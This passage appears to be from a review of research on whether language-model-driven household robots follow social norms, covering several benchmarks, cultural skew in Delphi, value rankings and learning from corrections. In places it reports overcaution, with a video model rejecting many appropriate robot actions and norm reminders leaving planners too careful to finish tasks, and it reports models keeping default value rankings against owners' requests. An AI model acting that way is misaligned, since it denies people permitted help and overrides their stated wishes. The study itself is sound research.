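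The true value of k is probably lower, because some of the descriptions contain more than facts. The bedroom description includes an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door is open, and the toy description includes a warning that the robot's movement may interfere with somebody. Even a neutral description hints at the norm, because its author knew the norm and chose the facts accordingly. For example, singling out the crossing from everything else on the street suggests that it matters.

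Retrieval may also have helped little because the five retrieved norms were irrelevant to the scene, which nobody checked. If the search for the mop task returned five norms about greeting neighbours, leaving them out of the plan was correct. The experiment shows that this search program was of little use to Gemini 3 Pro, but it doesn't show that planners already have all the norms they need.

NormPredictor is more practical than supplying scene facts because it doesn't need a person to describe every room. Its cues identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes and more than doubled compliance. However, its 1,100 training pictures covered the same eleven tasks as the test, so it learned only to recognise which of eleven norms applied, and a home will have many others.

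A designer could also add a permanent reminder to behave appropriately. The category cues suggest that this would help, but a person had picked most of them to suit the task, and a reminder about traffic rules wouldn't help in a kitchen. The cue for the directions task was one of the vaguest, a request for appropriate actions much like the 2023 tidying prompt. It raised compliance by about five points.

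### Judging actions in pictures and videos

Models do better when somebody else proposes the action. In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) collected 2,035 scenes from a robot's point of view, in places such as a pharmacy, a private home or a counselling room. For each scene, the model judges whether certain actions would be proper for the robot. At least three people labelled each action, and the majority label counted as correct. Fang and colleagues removed actions that could be judged without the picture.

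The main score is macro-F1. For each of the two labels, let P be the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and R the share of the actions deserving that label that the model finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 values. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 73.9, and people scored 89.6. Flipping a coin would score about 49, so GPT-5.5 was roughly 60% of the way from guessing to human performance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both did so poorly in NormAct with no cue, scored 71.2 and 71.5.

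Those scores can't be compared directly with the NormAct figures because the scenes, norms and scoring all differ. A direct test would show a model its own plans from NormAct and ask whether they were appropriate. If it rated most of the plans that broke a norm as inappropriate, that would clearly show a gap between judging norms and applying them.

GPT-5.5 was sometimes too permissive and sometimes too strict. It approved of a pharmacy robot loudly ordering a child away from dangerous drugs, though the annotators preferred a gentler approach. It also disapproved of a counselling robot getting tissues ready when a couple fell silent after a quarrel. Models did even worse on a second set of questions, in which they had to choose where the robot should stand or which path it should take.

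Che, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ-Video*, repeated the exercise with more than 2,000 short videos and over 16,000 labelled actions. The best of 48 models, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 79.5, against 86.9 for people. (This score averages four measures, so it isn't comparable with the one for pictures.) The detailed results for the generated videos show where the remaining gap comes from:

| Mistake | GPT-5.6-Luna | People |
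|---|---|---|
| Rejected an appropriate action | 26.0% | 10.5% |
| Approved an inappropriate action | 14.8% | 12.5% |

The model was nearly as good as people at spotting inappropriate actions, but it rejected far too many appropriate ones. In NormAct, by contrast, planners with no cue mostly ignored the norm. The contrast is only suggestive because the models and scenes differ, but it would fit with the directions task, where a reminder made the planners too careful to finish the job. If the contrast holds, a robot that used such a model to screen every action would break fewer norms but also refuse many harmless requests.

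Both benchmarks leave out most of the hard cases. When annotators disagreed, Fang and colleagues had experts decide whether to drop the action, and Che and colleagues excluded it. The human scores also come from people much like those who wrote the answers. For RobotEQ, these people had advanced degrees and a background in AI. For RobotEQ-Video, they were Chinese students judging scenes with Chinese characters. Che and colleagues made this choice to limit cultural bias.

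The video results do support NormAct's finding about scene facts. When Che and colleagues gave a VLM a written description of the fine details in a video, its judgements improved, even though it already had the video. Apparently even a model that has been asked about conduct can overlook the details that decide the answer.

### When does it help to supply norms?

Fang and colleagues also tried retrieval, and their abstract reports "consistent improvements" from it. They wrote documents on social norms, based partly on research into how close people like to stand to one another, and gave the model the one that matched each question. At first sight this contradicts NormAct, but the improvements depend on the model:

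| Model | Macro-F1 without retrieval | Macro-F1 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 60.3 | 69.2 |
| GUI-G2 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 61.9 | 64.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 72.2 |

Retrieval made almost no difference to the two strongest models. NormAct tested it only with Gemini 3 Pro, another strong model, and found a gain of 2.9 points. The two studies therefore found similar results for strong models and contradict each other less than their abstracts suggest.

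The difference between judging and planning might still matter. A question about whether to scold a child names the action, which makes it easy to find a relevant document. A planner can search using only the goal and the objects in view, and "mop" and "floor" may not lead to a norm about returning things. But the studies also used different documents and different ways of finding them, so they can't show how much of the difference in results is due to planning. Finding out would require running weaker models on NormAct with retrieval, or giving Gemini 3 Pro norms that somebody had checked for relevance.

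#### Which mug?

Another experiment shows how much a strong model can gain from norms that do fit. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions that could refer to several objects, where the robot needs a norm to understand which one is meant. For example, somebody in a kitchen asks for "the mug" when there is one clean mug and two dirty ones. They probably mean the clean one if they are serving drinks, and a dirty one if they are washing up.

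The test consists of 9,000 short text scenes generated from 51 originals. Each lists the objects and their condition, so the model doesn't have to find the relevant facts in a picture. GPT-4.1, the best model tested, chose the expected object in 57.0% of scenes. Adding a precise description in a formal language raised this only to 59.6%. When the prompt also listed the norms that the test was based on, the score rose to 99.6%. The average for all twelve models rose from 44% to 71%.

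Abrams and colleagues conclude that these models lack strong knowledge of implicit norms but can follow norms they are given. Their human data suggest a different reading. About ten people answered each of the 51 original questions, and they could select more than one object. Totals calculated from the published figures show that only 50% of answers consisted of the expected object alone, and another 34% included it along with others. These totals exclude the questions that Abrams and colleagues dropped because another object got the most votes.

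So GPT-4.1 without the list may have been about as uncertain as people were. One rule is that dirty items on the floor come before books when tidying a library, but only 31% of answers to those questions named only the expected object. No model could reliably infer that the test's designers intended this rule without seeing the list. The 99.6% result shows that GPT-4.1 can pick the right rule from a short list and apply it, which is useful for a household that has written its rules down. The result is weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 lacked common sense without the list.

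Together, NormAct and this experiment suggest that giving a model norms helps when they include the right one and the model wouldn't have chosen it on its own. A short list of house rules is likely to meet both conditions, but five entries drawn from 150,000 may not.

### How far do these results carry over to real robots?

NormAct has 550 scenes but only eleven tasks, and each task counts for an eleventh of the overall score, so one badly designed norm could move that score by up to nine points. Each planner also ran only once per scene. The scenes are short, and the planner chooses from a list of actions, so it doesn't have to control an arm or deal with a blurry camera. Real conditions would probably make norms harder to notice, although a robot that spends months in one home would have more chances to learn what matters there.

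The instructions may also have lowered compliance. They tell the planner that it lives in "AI Town" and ask for a sequence of actions that accomplishes the task, but when there is no cue, they don't ask it to behave considerately. In several tasks, they address the planner as a person who is hungry and wants to eat bread, or who is tired from shopping with a grandparent. The norms for a hungry guest aren't always the norms for a household robot, and a robot told to fetch bread for its owner might treat the dish differently.

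The artificial pictures are probably a smaller problem, at least for judging. GPT-5.5 scored 72.4 on RobotEQ's generated pictures and 75.4 on its real photographs. NormAct has no real scenes for comparison.

#### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all three of NormAct's planners and may well do better than 24.7%, but the tests that include them measure related abilities. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in simulated households, but the part of its benchmark on context-specific norms tells the robot what those norms are.

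Tests of software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, suggest a similar weakness. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simple-looking requests with unstated constraints, such as privacy or accessibility needs. An agent could discover the constraints by exploring its surroundings, but the best model passed only 48.3% of the scenarios. *AM-Bench* (2026) likewise found that agents complied less often with unclear constraints, and it advises users to state them before handing over a task. That advice is sensible for now, but it makes users responsible again for spelling out the constraints.

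*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on norms that pretraining could not supply. A newcomer enters a simulated café or shop where everybody follows an arbitrary rule, such as leaving by a particular door or queueing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, then has to complete errands without breaking it.

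Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the rule in advance, its score rose to 90.7%. On half of the rules, the best human performances averaged 88.0%. The models' prompt included a question at every step about what they thought the norm was, which revealed that there was one to find. A robot in a new home wouldn't have that hint about, say, a family's rule against sitting in a particular chair.

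The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others get a red cross, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed for more than 50 steps that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. During that time it saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but it dropped the belief only after it received a red cross itself. People in the same experiment said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes. A household robot that learned mainly from its own violations might have to take apart a model someone had finished building to find out that it shouldn't.

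## Whose norms does the default express?

Benchmarks of norm compliance measure agreement with particular people. Zhao and colleagues chose the norms in NormAct, and people with advanced degrees labelled the scenes in RobotEQ. A model with a perfect score on either would have learned what those people consider appropriate. The family that buys the robot may have other norms, expect different conduct from a machine than from a person, or rank conflicting values differently.

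### Defaults learned from particular people

Early evidence of cultural skew comes from Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Users described an action, and Delphi classed it as good, bad or discretionary. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, without giving it any general principles.

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) adapted psychologists' questionnaires on morality to find out which principles Delphi had picked up. Its answers gave more weight to personal rights and freedoms than to religion or community, and more to care and fairness than to authority, purity or loyalty. These answers resemble the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. Most of the annotators behind the training data seem to have fit that description, and Fraser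 and colleagues had predicted the match.

The evidence is indirect. For some of the training data, the researchers knew only that the annotators came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, so they had to rely on studies of who typically works there. They also couldn't retrain Delphi on other people's judgements to see whether its answers would change.

Another of their results matters more for a household robot. They gave Delphi 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his Caesar salad. People had given such behaviour an average rating of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi judged 11 of the 16 to be wrong. A robot with this default would confuse preferences with norms, and might correct an owner who likes to keep books in the kitchen.

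Delphi is five years old, and current models learn from much more text. RobotEQ-Video (2026) provides some evidence of how well they match people outside the West. It found that the American model GPT-5.6-Luna came fairly close to the judgements of one group of Chinese students. Without American labels for the same scenes, we can't tell whether the model would have come closer to Americans.

In *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) asked people in China and the United States which action a household robot should take in a number of scenarios. Researchers could put the same scenarios to a language model and compare its answers with those from each country.

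Defenders of the prior can reply that people disagree less about half-eaten bananas than about authority or religion, and that the default is only a starting point. A designer could also tell the model where the home is, which changes the context c in p(θ | c). That helps only if the model's information about the place is accurate. Even then, the information describes a country rather than a family, and neighbours disagree about things like wearing shoes indoors.

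#### What a majority label hides

Researchers usually turn several people's judgements into one correct answer by majority vote. MessySurfaces, for example, has a single correct answer for nearly every object, although its annotators often disagreed.

Suppose 60% of people would want a robot to recycle the old magazines beside the sofa, and 40% would want to keep them. If five randomly chosen annotators vote, the majority has a 32% chance of choosing "keep". Whichever answer wins, the label doesn't show that the question was close.

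The robot needs that information to weigh the possible mistakes, as it did with the Lego car. If wrongly recycling the magazines is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping them, the robot should leave them alone even though most people would recycle them.

A majority label also doesn't show who disagrees. If 20 household questions all split 60 to 40 and people's answers to different questions are unrelated, the average person disagrees with the default on eight of them, and few people are far from that average. But if the answers follow religion or upbringing, the same 40% of people may disagree with the default on all 20, which would make it useless to them even though it still matches 60% of answers overall. Fraser and colleagues warn that the views a majority vote leaves out may belong disproportionately to groups that are already marginalised.

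A model could instead predict how opinions are distributed, which would at least help the robot decide about the magazines. Fraser and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They ask what a machine should do if 70% of annotators consider an action right and 30% consider it wrong. They also cite a large survey in which most people preferred a self-driving car to run over business executives rather than homeless people. That may describe public opinion accurately, but it would be a terrible rule for a car. Public opinion is probably a better guide to handling household objects, since the main thing at stake is usually what the owner wants.

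### Norms for people and norms for robots

Most writing about conduct concerns people. A friend who helps tidy a desk may glimpse a bank statement and soon forget it, but a robot's camera may record it, and the desk's owner may not know where the image goes. The norm against reading other people's letters doesn't settle whether the robot should look at the desk at all.

People's expectations also depend on what the robot looks like. *To Smile or Not to Smile* reports an online survey about two delivery robots, the expressive Dax and the plainer Starship. Participants rated Dax as warmer and more competent, but the camera in its visible head also raised worries about data storage. A text description such as "the robot enters the bedroom" leaves out this kind of detail.

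Some norms for robots have hardly any equivalent between friends. The ten household norms that Li and colleagues used include following the owner's commands and maximising the owner's interests. It is also unclear how many human norms people expect robots to follow. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) points out that courts use a shared understanding of how people typically behave to judge whether somebody acted reasonably. It calls for research on whether people apply the same norms to robots, and warns that somebody making a split-second decision may not trust a robot to follow them.

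#### The same act by a robot and a person

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, tested whether language models pick up this difference. They repeated three studies of people's reactions to robots, replacing the participants with language models.

One study covered how a robot should communicate after events such as dropping a box or driving between two people in conversation. The options included apologising, explaining, asking for help and carrying on without comment. The other two studies used short descriptions of behaviour, such as a nurse bringing a sick boy a big present. Participants rated how desirable, intentional and surprising each behaviour was. Some read that a robot had done it, and others read that a person had.

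The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's. It is 1 when both put the behaviours in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Rating | Robot acts | Person acts | Difference between robot and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Intentional | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Surprising | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

GPT-4 ranked the behaviours much as people did, but it tended to give each behaviour the same score whoever the actor was, so it mostly failed to predict how people's ratings would change with the actor. Such a model can still do well in the first two columns, because giving someone a present and punching them get very different ratings regardless of who does it. Stating in the prompts that the actor was a robot wasn't enough to change the default.

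Correlations of this kind also miss a general bias, because adding two points to every rating doesn't change their order. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's ratings of whether a robot should say what was happening or what it would do next were 1.8 points higher than people's. A robot that spoke whenever GPT-4's rating reached 4 would narrate far too much. GPT-4 also rated robots' behaviour 1.3 points more desirable than people did on a scale from −5 to 5, and the behaviours it overrated included knocking out a fleeing burglar.

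When GPT-4 received video frames and dialogue instead of a written description, the average correlation in the communication study fell from 0.82 to 0.57. It described only half of the videos correctly and missed that a robot had forced people to step out of its way. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the correlations in all the studies.

Many norms for human conduct also apply to robots. People judged the behaviours in the first two columns similarly whether a human or a robot acted. The last column comes from behaviours that earlier researchers had reported because people judged robots and humans differently. A default based on human conduct may therefore be right most of the time and need correcting for a limited set of exceptions, especially those involving cameras and recordings.

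These results are also for a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may distinguish better between robots and people. RobotEQ can't show whether they do, because it doesn't include the same actions performed by a person. Its labels are still more useful than text about people because they concern what a robot should do.

### Choosing between values

Even a family that accepts all the usual norms has to decide which matters most when they conflict. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested how models make that choice. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can dry the floor so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her. Both are reasonable, so the choice shows which value the model puts first.

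Their benchmark, RobotValues, contains 8,707 such scenes with 59,612 candidate actions, or about seven per scene. Each scene has an image from the robot's point of view and a description of its task and the situation. Each action has a label for the value it prioritises. These labels use Li and colleagues' ten norms:

| Norm | Meaning | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Protect people from danger | 27.0% |
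| Accommodation | Fit in with what people are doing | 22.1% |
| Consideration | Take people's feelings into account | 14.9% |
| Privacy | Protect people's privacy | 8.1% |
| Efficiency | Complete the task efficiently | 7.8% |
| Honesty | Tell the truth | 7.0% |
| Compliance | Obey social rules | 5.4% |
| Command | Follow the owner's commands | 3.6% |
| Loyalty | Maximise the owner's interests | 2.7% |
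| Security | Safeguard sensitive information | 1.4% |

#### From choices to a ranking

Han and colleagues tested ten VLMs used in robotics, most of them small models with two to eight billion parameters. They asked each model five times per scene to choose the most appropriate action, with the options in a different order each time.

A choice counts as a set of comparisons. Suppose the robot in the hallway can dry the floor (safety), comfort the woman (consideration) or leave her alone (privacy). If it dries the floor, the choice counts once for safety over consideration and once for safety over privacy. It doesn't show how consideration compares with privacy.

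The Bradley-Terry model turns thousands of these comparisons into a ranking. It gives each norm i a positive weight wᵢ, such that

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best explain the choices. If safety beats privacy in 80 of 100 comparisons, its weight should be about four times as large. If privacy's weight is in turn twice that of efficiency, the model predicts that safety will beat efficiency eight times out of nine, even if the two never met. The published score is the logarithm of a norm's weight minus the average logarithm for all ten norms, so a positive score means that the norm wins more than is typical.

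Safety and accommodation consistently scored high, while privacy and security scored low for several models. The small number of privacy actions doesn't explain privacy's low scores, because a norm can lose a comparison only when one of its actions is available.

The ranking gives each norm one score averaged across scenes, even though a model might sensibly put safety first beside a hot stove and privacy first outside a bathroom door. Han and colleagues also give no ranking of people's own choices in these scenes. They cite studies in which users said privacy at home was important to them, but someone who cares about privacy may still want the robot to prevent a fall first. The results show that the models rank the norms, but they do not establish whether the ranking is a bad one.

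An owner would have no easy way to discover how a VLM ranks safety and privacy, because the ranking exists only as a tendency across thousands of choices. In a reward function, somebody would have written the weights down as numbers.

#### Telling a model to choose differently

In a second test, the prompt told the model which value to prioritise. Sometimes this was the value of the action it had chosen by default, and sometimes it was a different one. The averages here are calculated from the ten published scores:

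| | Requested value matches the default | Requested value conflicts with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 73.9% | 19.3% |
| Range across models | 65.3–79.7% | 13.4–24.6% |
| Choosing at random | About 35% | About 20% |

When the request conflicted with the default, the models chose wrongly about 80% of the time, about as often as if they had picked actions at random. But they weren't simply guessing, because they did much better than chance when the request matched their default.

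A rough calculation separates the possible causes. Suppose a model repeats its default in a share a of cases, follows the instruction correctly in a share b, and picks at random in the remaining share c. Then

a + b + 0.35c = 0.739

b + 0.20c = 0.193

a + b + c = 1

The solution is a ≈ 0.49, b ≈ 0.11 and c ≈ 0.40. On these figures, the models stuck to their default about half the time and were confused in much of the rest. This is only an illustration, because the true shares may well differ between matching and conflicting requests.

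Han and colleagues asked the models which value an action prioritised. When the models answered correctly, they followed conflicting requests more often, but still only 15.9% to 29.3% of the time. Failure to match actions to values therefore explains only part of the problem. The rest most likely arises because the models favour the default, although small models may also be poor at following instructions in general.

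When the prompt named a more specific value, such as protecting an item labelled for someone with an allergy, average accuracy on conflicting requests rose slightly, to about 25%.

Training helped much more. Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 70% of the scenes, with the requested value in the prompt. On scenes it hadn't seen, its accuracy on conflicting requests rose from 18.0% to 77.8%. This is good evidence that the default can be changed. However, the test labels came from the same process as the training labels, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to that process. On a separate test of choosing text responses that express a requested value, the model's accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%.

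The experiment didn't include the large models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. These may follow such requests better, and Kim and colleagues report cases in which models in their simulated households followed stated rules even after the rules had been reversed.

#### Who decided what each action stands for?

Language models generated nearly everything in RobotValues, including the reactions its labels are based on. For each scene, a language model wrote how everyone affected might react to each action and whether they would support it. Another query then used these invented reactions to identify the value that the action prioritised, and GPT-5.4-mini matched that value to one of the ten norms.

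The scenes draw on respondents to the World Values Survey from 64 countries. One is based on a married 53-year-old woman in urban Libya who works part-time and lives with her parents-in-law. Her details come from the survey, but a language model predicted her reaction to the robot. If that model absorbed mostly Western ideas about privacy, the predicted reactions may reflect those ideas even in scenes based on people from other parts of the world.

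Two of the researchers checked about 100 examples at each stage and agreed closely with the automated checks on whether an action fitted its value and whether the written reactions supported that value. This shows that the labels are consistent with the generated reactions. Testing whether the reactions are realistic would require showing the scenes to people in those countries.

In defence of the commonsense prior, every robot has to settle such conflicts somehow, and a hand-written reward function would impose its designer's ranking on every home. This suggests that manufacturers should measure and publish their robots' rankings, so that buyers can at least see what the default favours.

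### Could a robot learn its household's norms instead?

If any fixed default expresses somebody else's norms, a robot might do better to start with few assumptions and learn which norms its own household enforces. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) calls this normative competence, the ability to work out a community's enforced norms from interaction alone, without relying on what a model absorbed in training. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the paper comparing reward functions to incomplete contracts.

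The experiment uses text instead of robots. A small language model plays a newcomer who joins two others in discussing exam questions. The other two follow a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol in every message. If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, they reply only "No response." If it complies, they share their reasoning, which makes the newcomer more likely to answer correctly. The 48 norms are deliberately silly so that the newcomer's training data can't help it.

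The newcomer largely failed to follow the norm when it could only remember the last ten discussions, even with Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that studied earlier conversations and edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. With the best of four designs, which simply edited each message to resemble those of established members, the newcomer followed the norm about 61% of the time on average. Inserting a symbol was fairly easy, but using a word an exact number of times was much harder.

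#### Norms and habits

In the more revealing experiment, the established members had personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm was to use a lightning bolt, while individual members also used a star, the word "side" or the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer concluded that every message must contain all four. Versions of the newcomer that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits.

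In principle, the newcomer had evidence to tell compulsory features from optional ones. If one member never uses a star and the others still talk to that member, the star can't be compulsory. Wynn and colleagues suggest that a competent learner would consider whether leaving a particular feature out of a message would have drawn a penalty.

The models kept copying habits even when doing so interfered with the task. In one case, messages were limited to 200 words and one member habitually opened with a sonnet. Copying the sonnet left little room for the answer or the norm, and both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply. Studies have found that young children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

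A robot could easily make the same mistake in a home. Suppose a family insists that everyone take off their shoes at the door, and the father always drops his car keys in the fruit bowl. A robot that copied both would put everybody's keys in the fruit bowl.

These experiments make the task harder than it would be in most homes, because a commonsense prior can't help with silly norms. A language model's training text describes many families with a no-shoes rule and few with a rule about keys and fruit. A robot with this prior could treat the shoes as a likely norm and the keys as a likely habit, then watch for evidence either way. The household would still determine which of the candidate norms apply. Nobody has shown that models can do this reliably, but it is more promising than learning from nothing, which would leave the robot without guidance on its first day.

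Learning from the household also doesn't guarantee that the robot will serve everyone in it. A community can enforce almost any rule, including unfair ones. If a family scolds its daughter for leaving dishes on the table but never its son, a robot that learned the family's norms perfectly would clear up after him and leave her plate for her to clear.

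## How does the default yield to a household's own wishes?

A family that dislikes the robot's default can correct it. Suppose the robot puts the Lego car in the toy box every evening, but the family wants it on the desk. Each time someone moves the car to the desk and tells the robot to leave it there, the robot gets personalised feedback. The posterior formula gives the number of corrections it should take to overturn the default.

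### Counting corrections

The numbers in this example are illustrative. By default, the robot assumes the family wants the car put away. A family that wants it left out will correct the robot with probability 0.9. A family that generally wants it put away will still say "leave it out" with probability 0.2, perhaps because a child hasn't finished playing. A correction is therefore 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the family wants the car left out.

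If the default starts with a probability of 0.8, the rival starts with 0.2. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling gives

P(leave it out | one correction) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.53

So a single correction makes the rival account slightly more likely than the default. Each further correction multiplies the odds by another 4.5. The table gives the probability of "leave it out" for this default and for a more confident one:

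| Corrections so far | Default starts at 0.8 | Default starts at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The more confident default takes four corrections to overturn. A robot with no default, which gave each account 0.5, would reach 0.82 after one correction. If the default had favoured leaving the car out, the family wouldn't have had to say anything. A good default therefore reduces the feedback a robot needs, but overturning an overconfident wrong one takes more feedback than starting with none.

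The number of corrections needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds, though, so a default that starts at 0.999 takes just one more correction than a default of 0.99. Clearer feedback also helps. Somebody who wanted the car put away would be unlikely to say "we always leave finished models out". If the probability of their saying it is only 0.02, hearing it twice is enough to overturn a default of 0.99.

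This calculation treats corrections as independent, but they often aren't. Three corrections made on one evening because the same child is still playing provide little more evidence than one.

Most robots that use a language model add a household's correction to the model's prompt. In the small 2023 study of preferences, one added sentence was usually enough to change GPT-4's choice, but an owner can't tell in advance whether a model will treat a particular default as 80% or 99% certain.

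### From a few examples to a rule

A correction about the car doesn't settle what the robot should do with a model aeroplane. TidyBot, which Wu and colleagues built in 2023, uses a language model to turn a few examples into a general rule. For instance, the owner says that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. The system writes these placements as lines of code and has the language model complete a final comment that summarises them. The model writes that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet.

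A second prompt contains this summary and a list of new objects. The model then assigns a white shirt to the drawer and black socks to the closet. With the summary, the robot's image classifier only has to tell light clothes from dark ones instead of recognising every garment. The same method can also learn how to handle objects, for example that shirts should be placed carefully and socks tossed.

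Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario included two examples for every shelf, drawer or other destination, four to ten in total. The language model, a version of GPT-3, chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. In physical tests, the robot TidyBot put away 85.0% of objects correctly.

The clothing examples also fit another rule, that light shirts and all socks go in the drawer, which would put black socks there too. The owner hasn't said which rule is right, so the model sorts by colour because of its training. TidyBot acts on the one summary it gets without checking it with the owner.

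### Choosing between several rules

A robot can instead keep several possible rules and ask questions to choose between them. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, use this method for a robot that puts groceries in a refrigerator:

1. A VLM turns a small number of demonstrations into text that describes where the person put each item.
2. A language model proposes several preferences that fit all the demonstrations. The system gives them equal probability.
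3. The system makes a plan for each preference and checks whether one of these plans would be good enough given everything it still considers likely. If so, the robot uses that plan.
4. Otherwise, the language model writes yes-or-no questions about the differences between the preferences, and the system asks the most informative one.
5. The system updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and returns to step 3.

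The most informative question q* is the one that is expected to reduce uncertainty the most:

q* = argmax_q ( H[P(θ)] − E_o H[P(θ | q, o)] )

Here θ is a candidate preference, o is the person's answer, E_o is the average over possible answers, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With four equally likely candidates, H is 2 bits. If people with two of the four preferences would answer "yes" to a question, either answer leaves two candidates, or 1 bit. If only people with one of the four would answer "yes", an average of about 1.2 bits remains, so the question that splits the candidates evenly is better. The system estimates these answers by having a language model play a person with each preference.

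The check in step 3 means that the robot doesn't have to identify the preference exactly. For each plan, the system calculates how far it falls short of the best available plan under each candidate, then averages these shortfalls:

Σᵢ P(θᵢ) · [ max_ξ′ R(ξ′, θᵢ) − R(ξ, θᵢ) ] ≤ ε

R(ξ, θᵢ) is the share of placements in plan ξ that satisfy preference θᵢ, and ε is the shortfall the designer will accept. If the candidate preferences differ only about eggs and there are no eggs to put away, the robot asks no questions.

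On 100 simulated test cases with two demonstrations each, APRICOT found a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. It was more accurate and asked fewer questions than two versions in which the language model controlled the questioning. However, a language model also played the user, and APRICOT uses a language model to estimate the user's answers, so real people may be harder for it to predict.

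Wang and colleagues assume that the true preference starts with some probability. In practice, any preference that the language model doesn't propose starts at zero and stays there. APRICOT treats all its candidates equally, but it still relies on a commonsense prior to choose them. Somebody who arranges the refrigerator by which grandchild likes each food may never be asked about it. This may explain some of the 42% of failures.

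### Corrections in ordinary words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses remarks such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to change the robot's features, the quantities its reward function depends on. GPT-4o can add a feature for the distance to the laptop, widen that feature to cover all electronics, or remove a feature that doesn't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. The person's demonstrations then determine the weight of each feature through Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior.

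In seven simple navigation tasks, FLEX scored an average of 0.99, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. An older method that could only add features averaged 0.75. GPT-4o averaged 0.80 when asked to rewrite all the features at once, so separating the edits helped.

Twelve people also corrected a simulated robot arm by typing to it, and they rated FLEX higher than two older methods on understanding what they meant. But the researchers had assigned each participant a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study didn't test participants' own wishes. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* states that the model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences.

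Common sense can save the most feedback when the robot uses it to extend a correction to similar objects, so that one remark about a laptop also protects every phone in the house. But this can cause new mistakes. If a family asks the robot to leave the Lego car out, for example, it may start leaving every loose brick on the floor too.

### A week in a simulated home

The robot also has to remember what people told it and use it days later, often without a reminder. LUDIUS, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, tests this in six simulated weeks of household life. Three weeks follow an older couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The other three focus on requests that affect several people, on safety, and on the customs of a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes and 210 that only provide background.

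In each episode, the model receives the residents' speech and a panoramic picture of the room. It controls the robot with commands such as speaking, knocking, picking something up or handing it over. A language model plays the residents, who react to what the robot does. House rules are always in the model's instructions, but the model has to look up residents' preferences in a memory of earlier days.

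The simulator can check the result of many episodes directly. For example, Margaret says that her bowl is the blue one, while Arthur's is green, and later asks for her "usual bowl". The robot passes if she is holding the blue bowl at the end. When the result depends on what the robot said, a language model judges it. This judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 46 of 50 sampled items.

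These are the pass rates of the seven models that Kim and colleagues class as frontier models:

| Model | All episodes | Seollal week, with stated house rules | Week with several people's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 85% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 87% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% | 82% | 71% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 77% | 65% |
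| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 37% | 13% |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is only about 11 episodes, so it may be due to chance. GPT-4o, which is much older than the others, often wrote replies without using the command to speak them, so the residents didn't hear them. Kimi K3, the best model with openly available weights, passed 69.3%.

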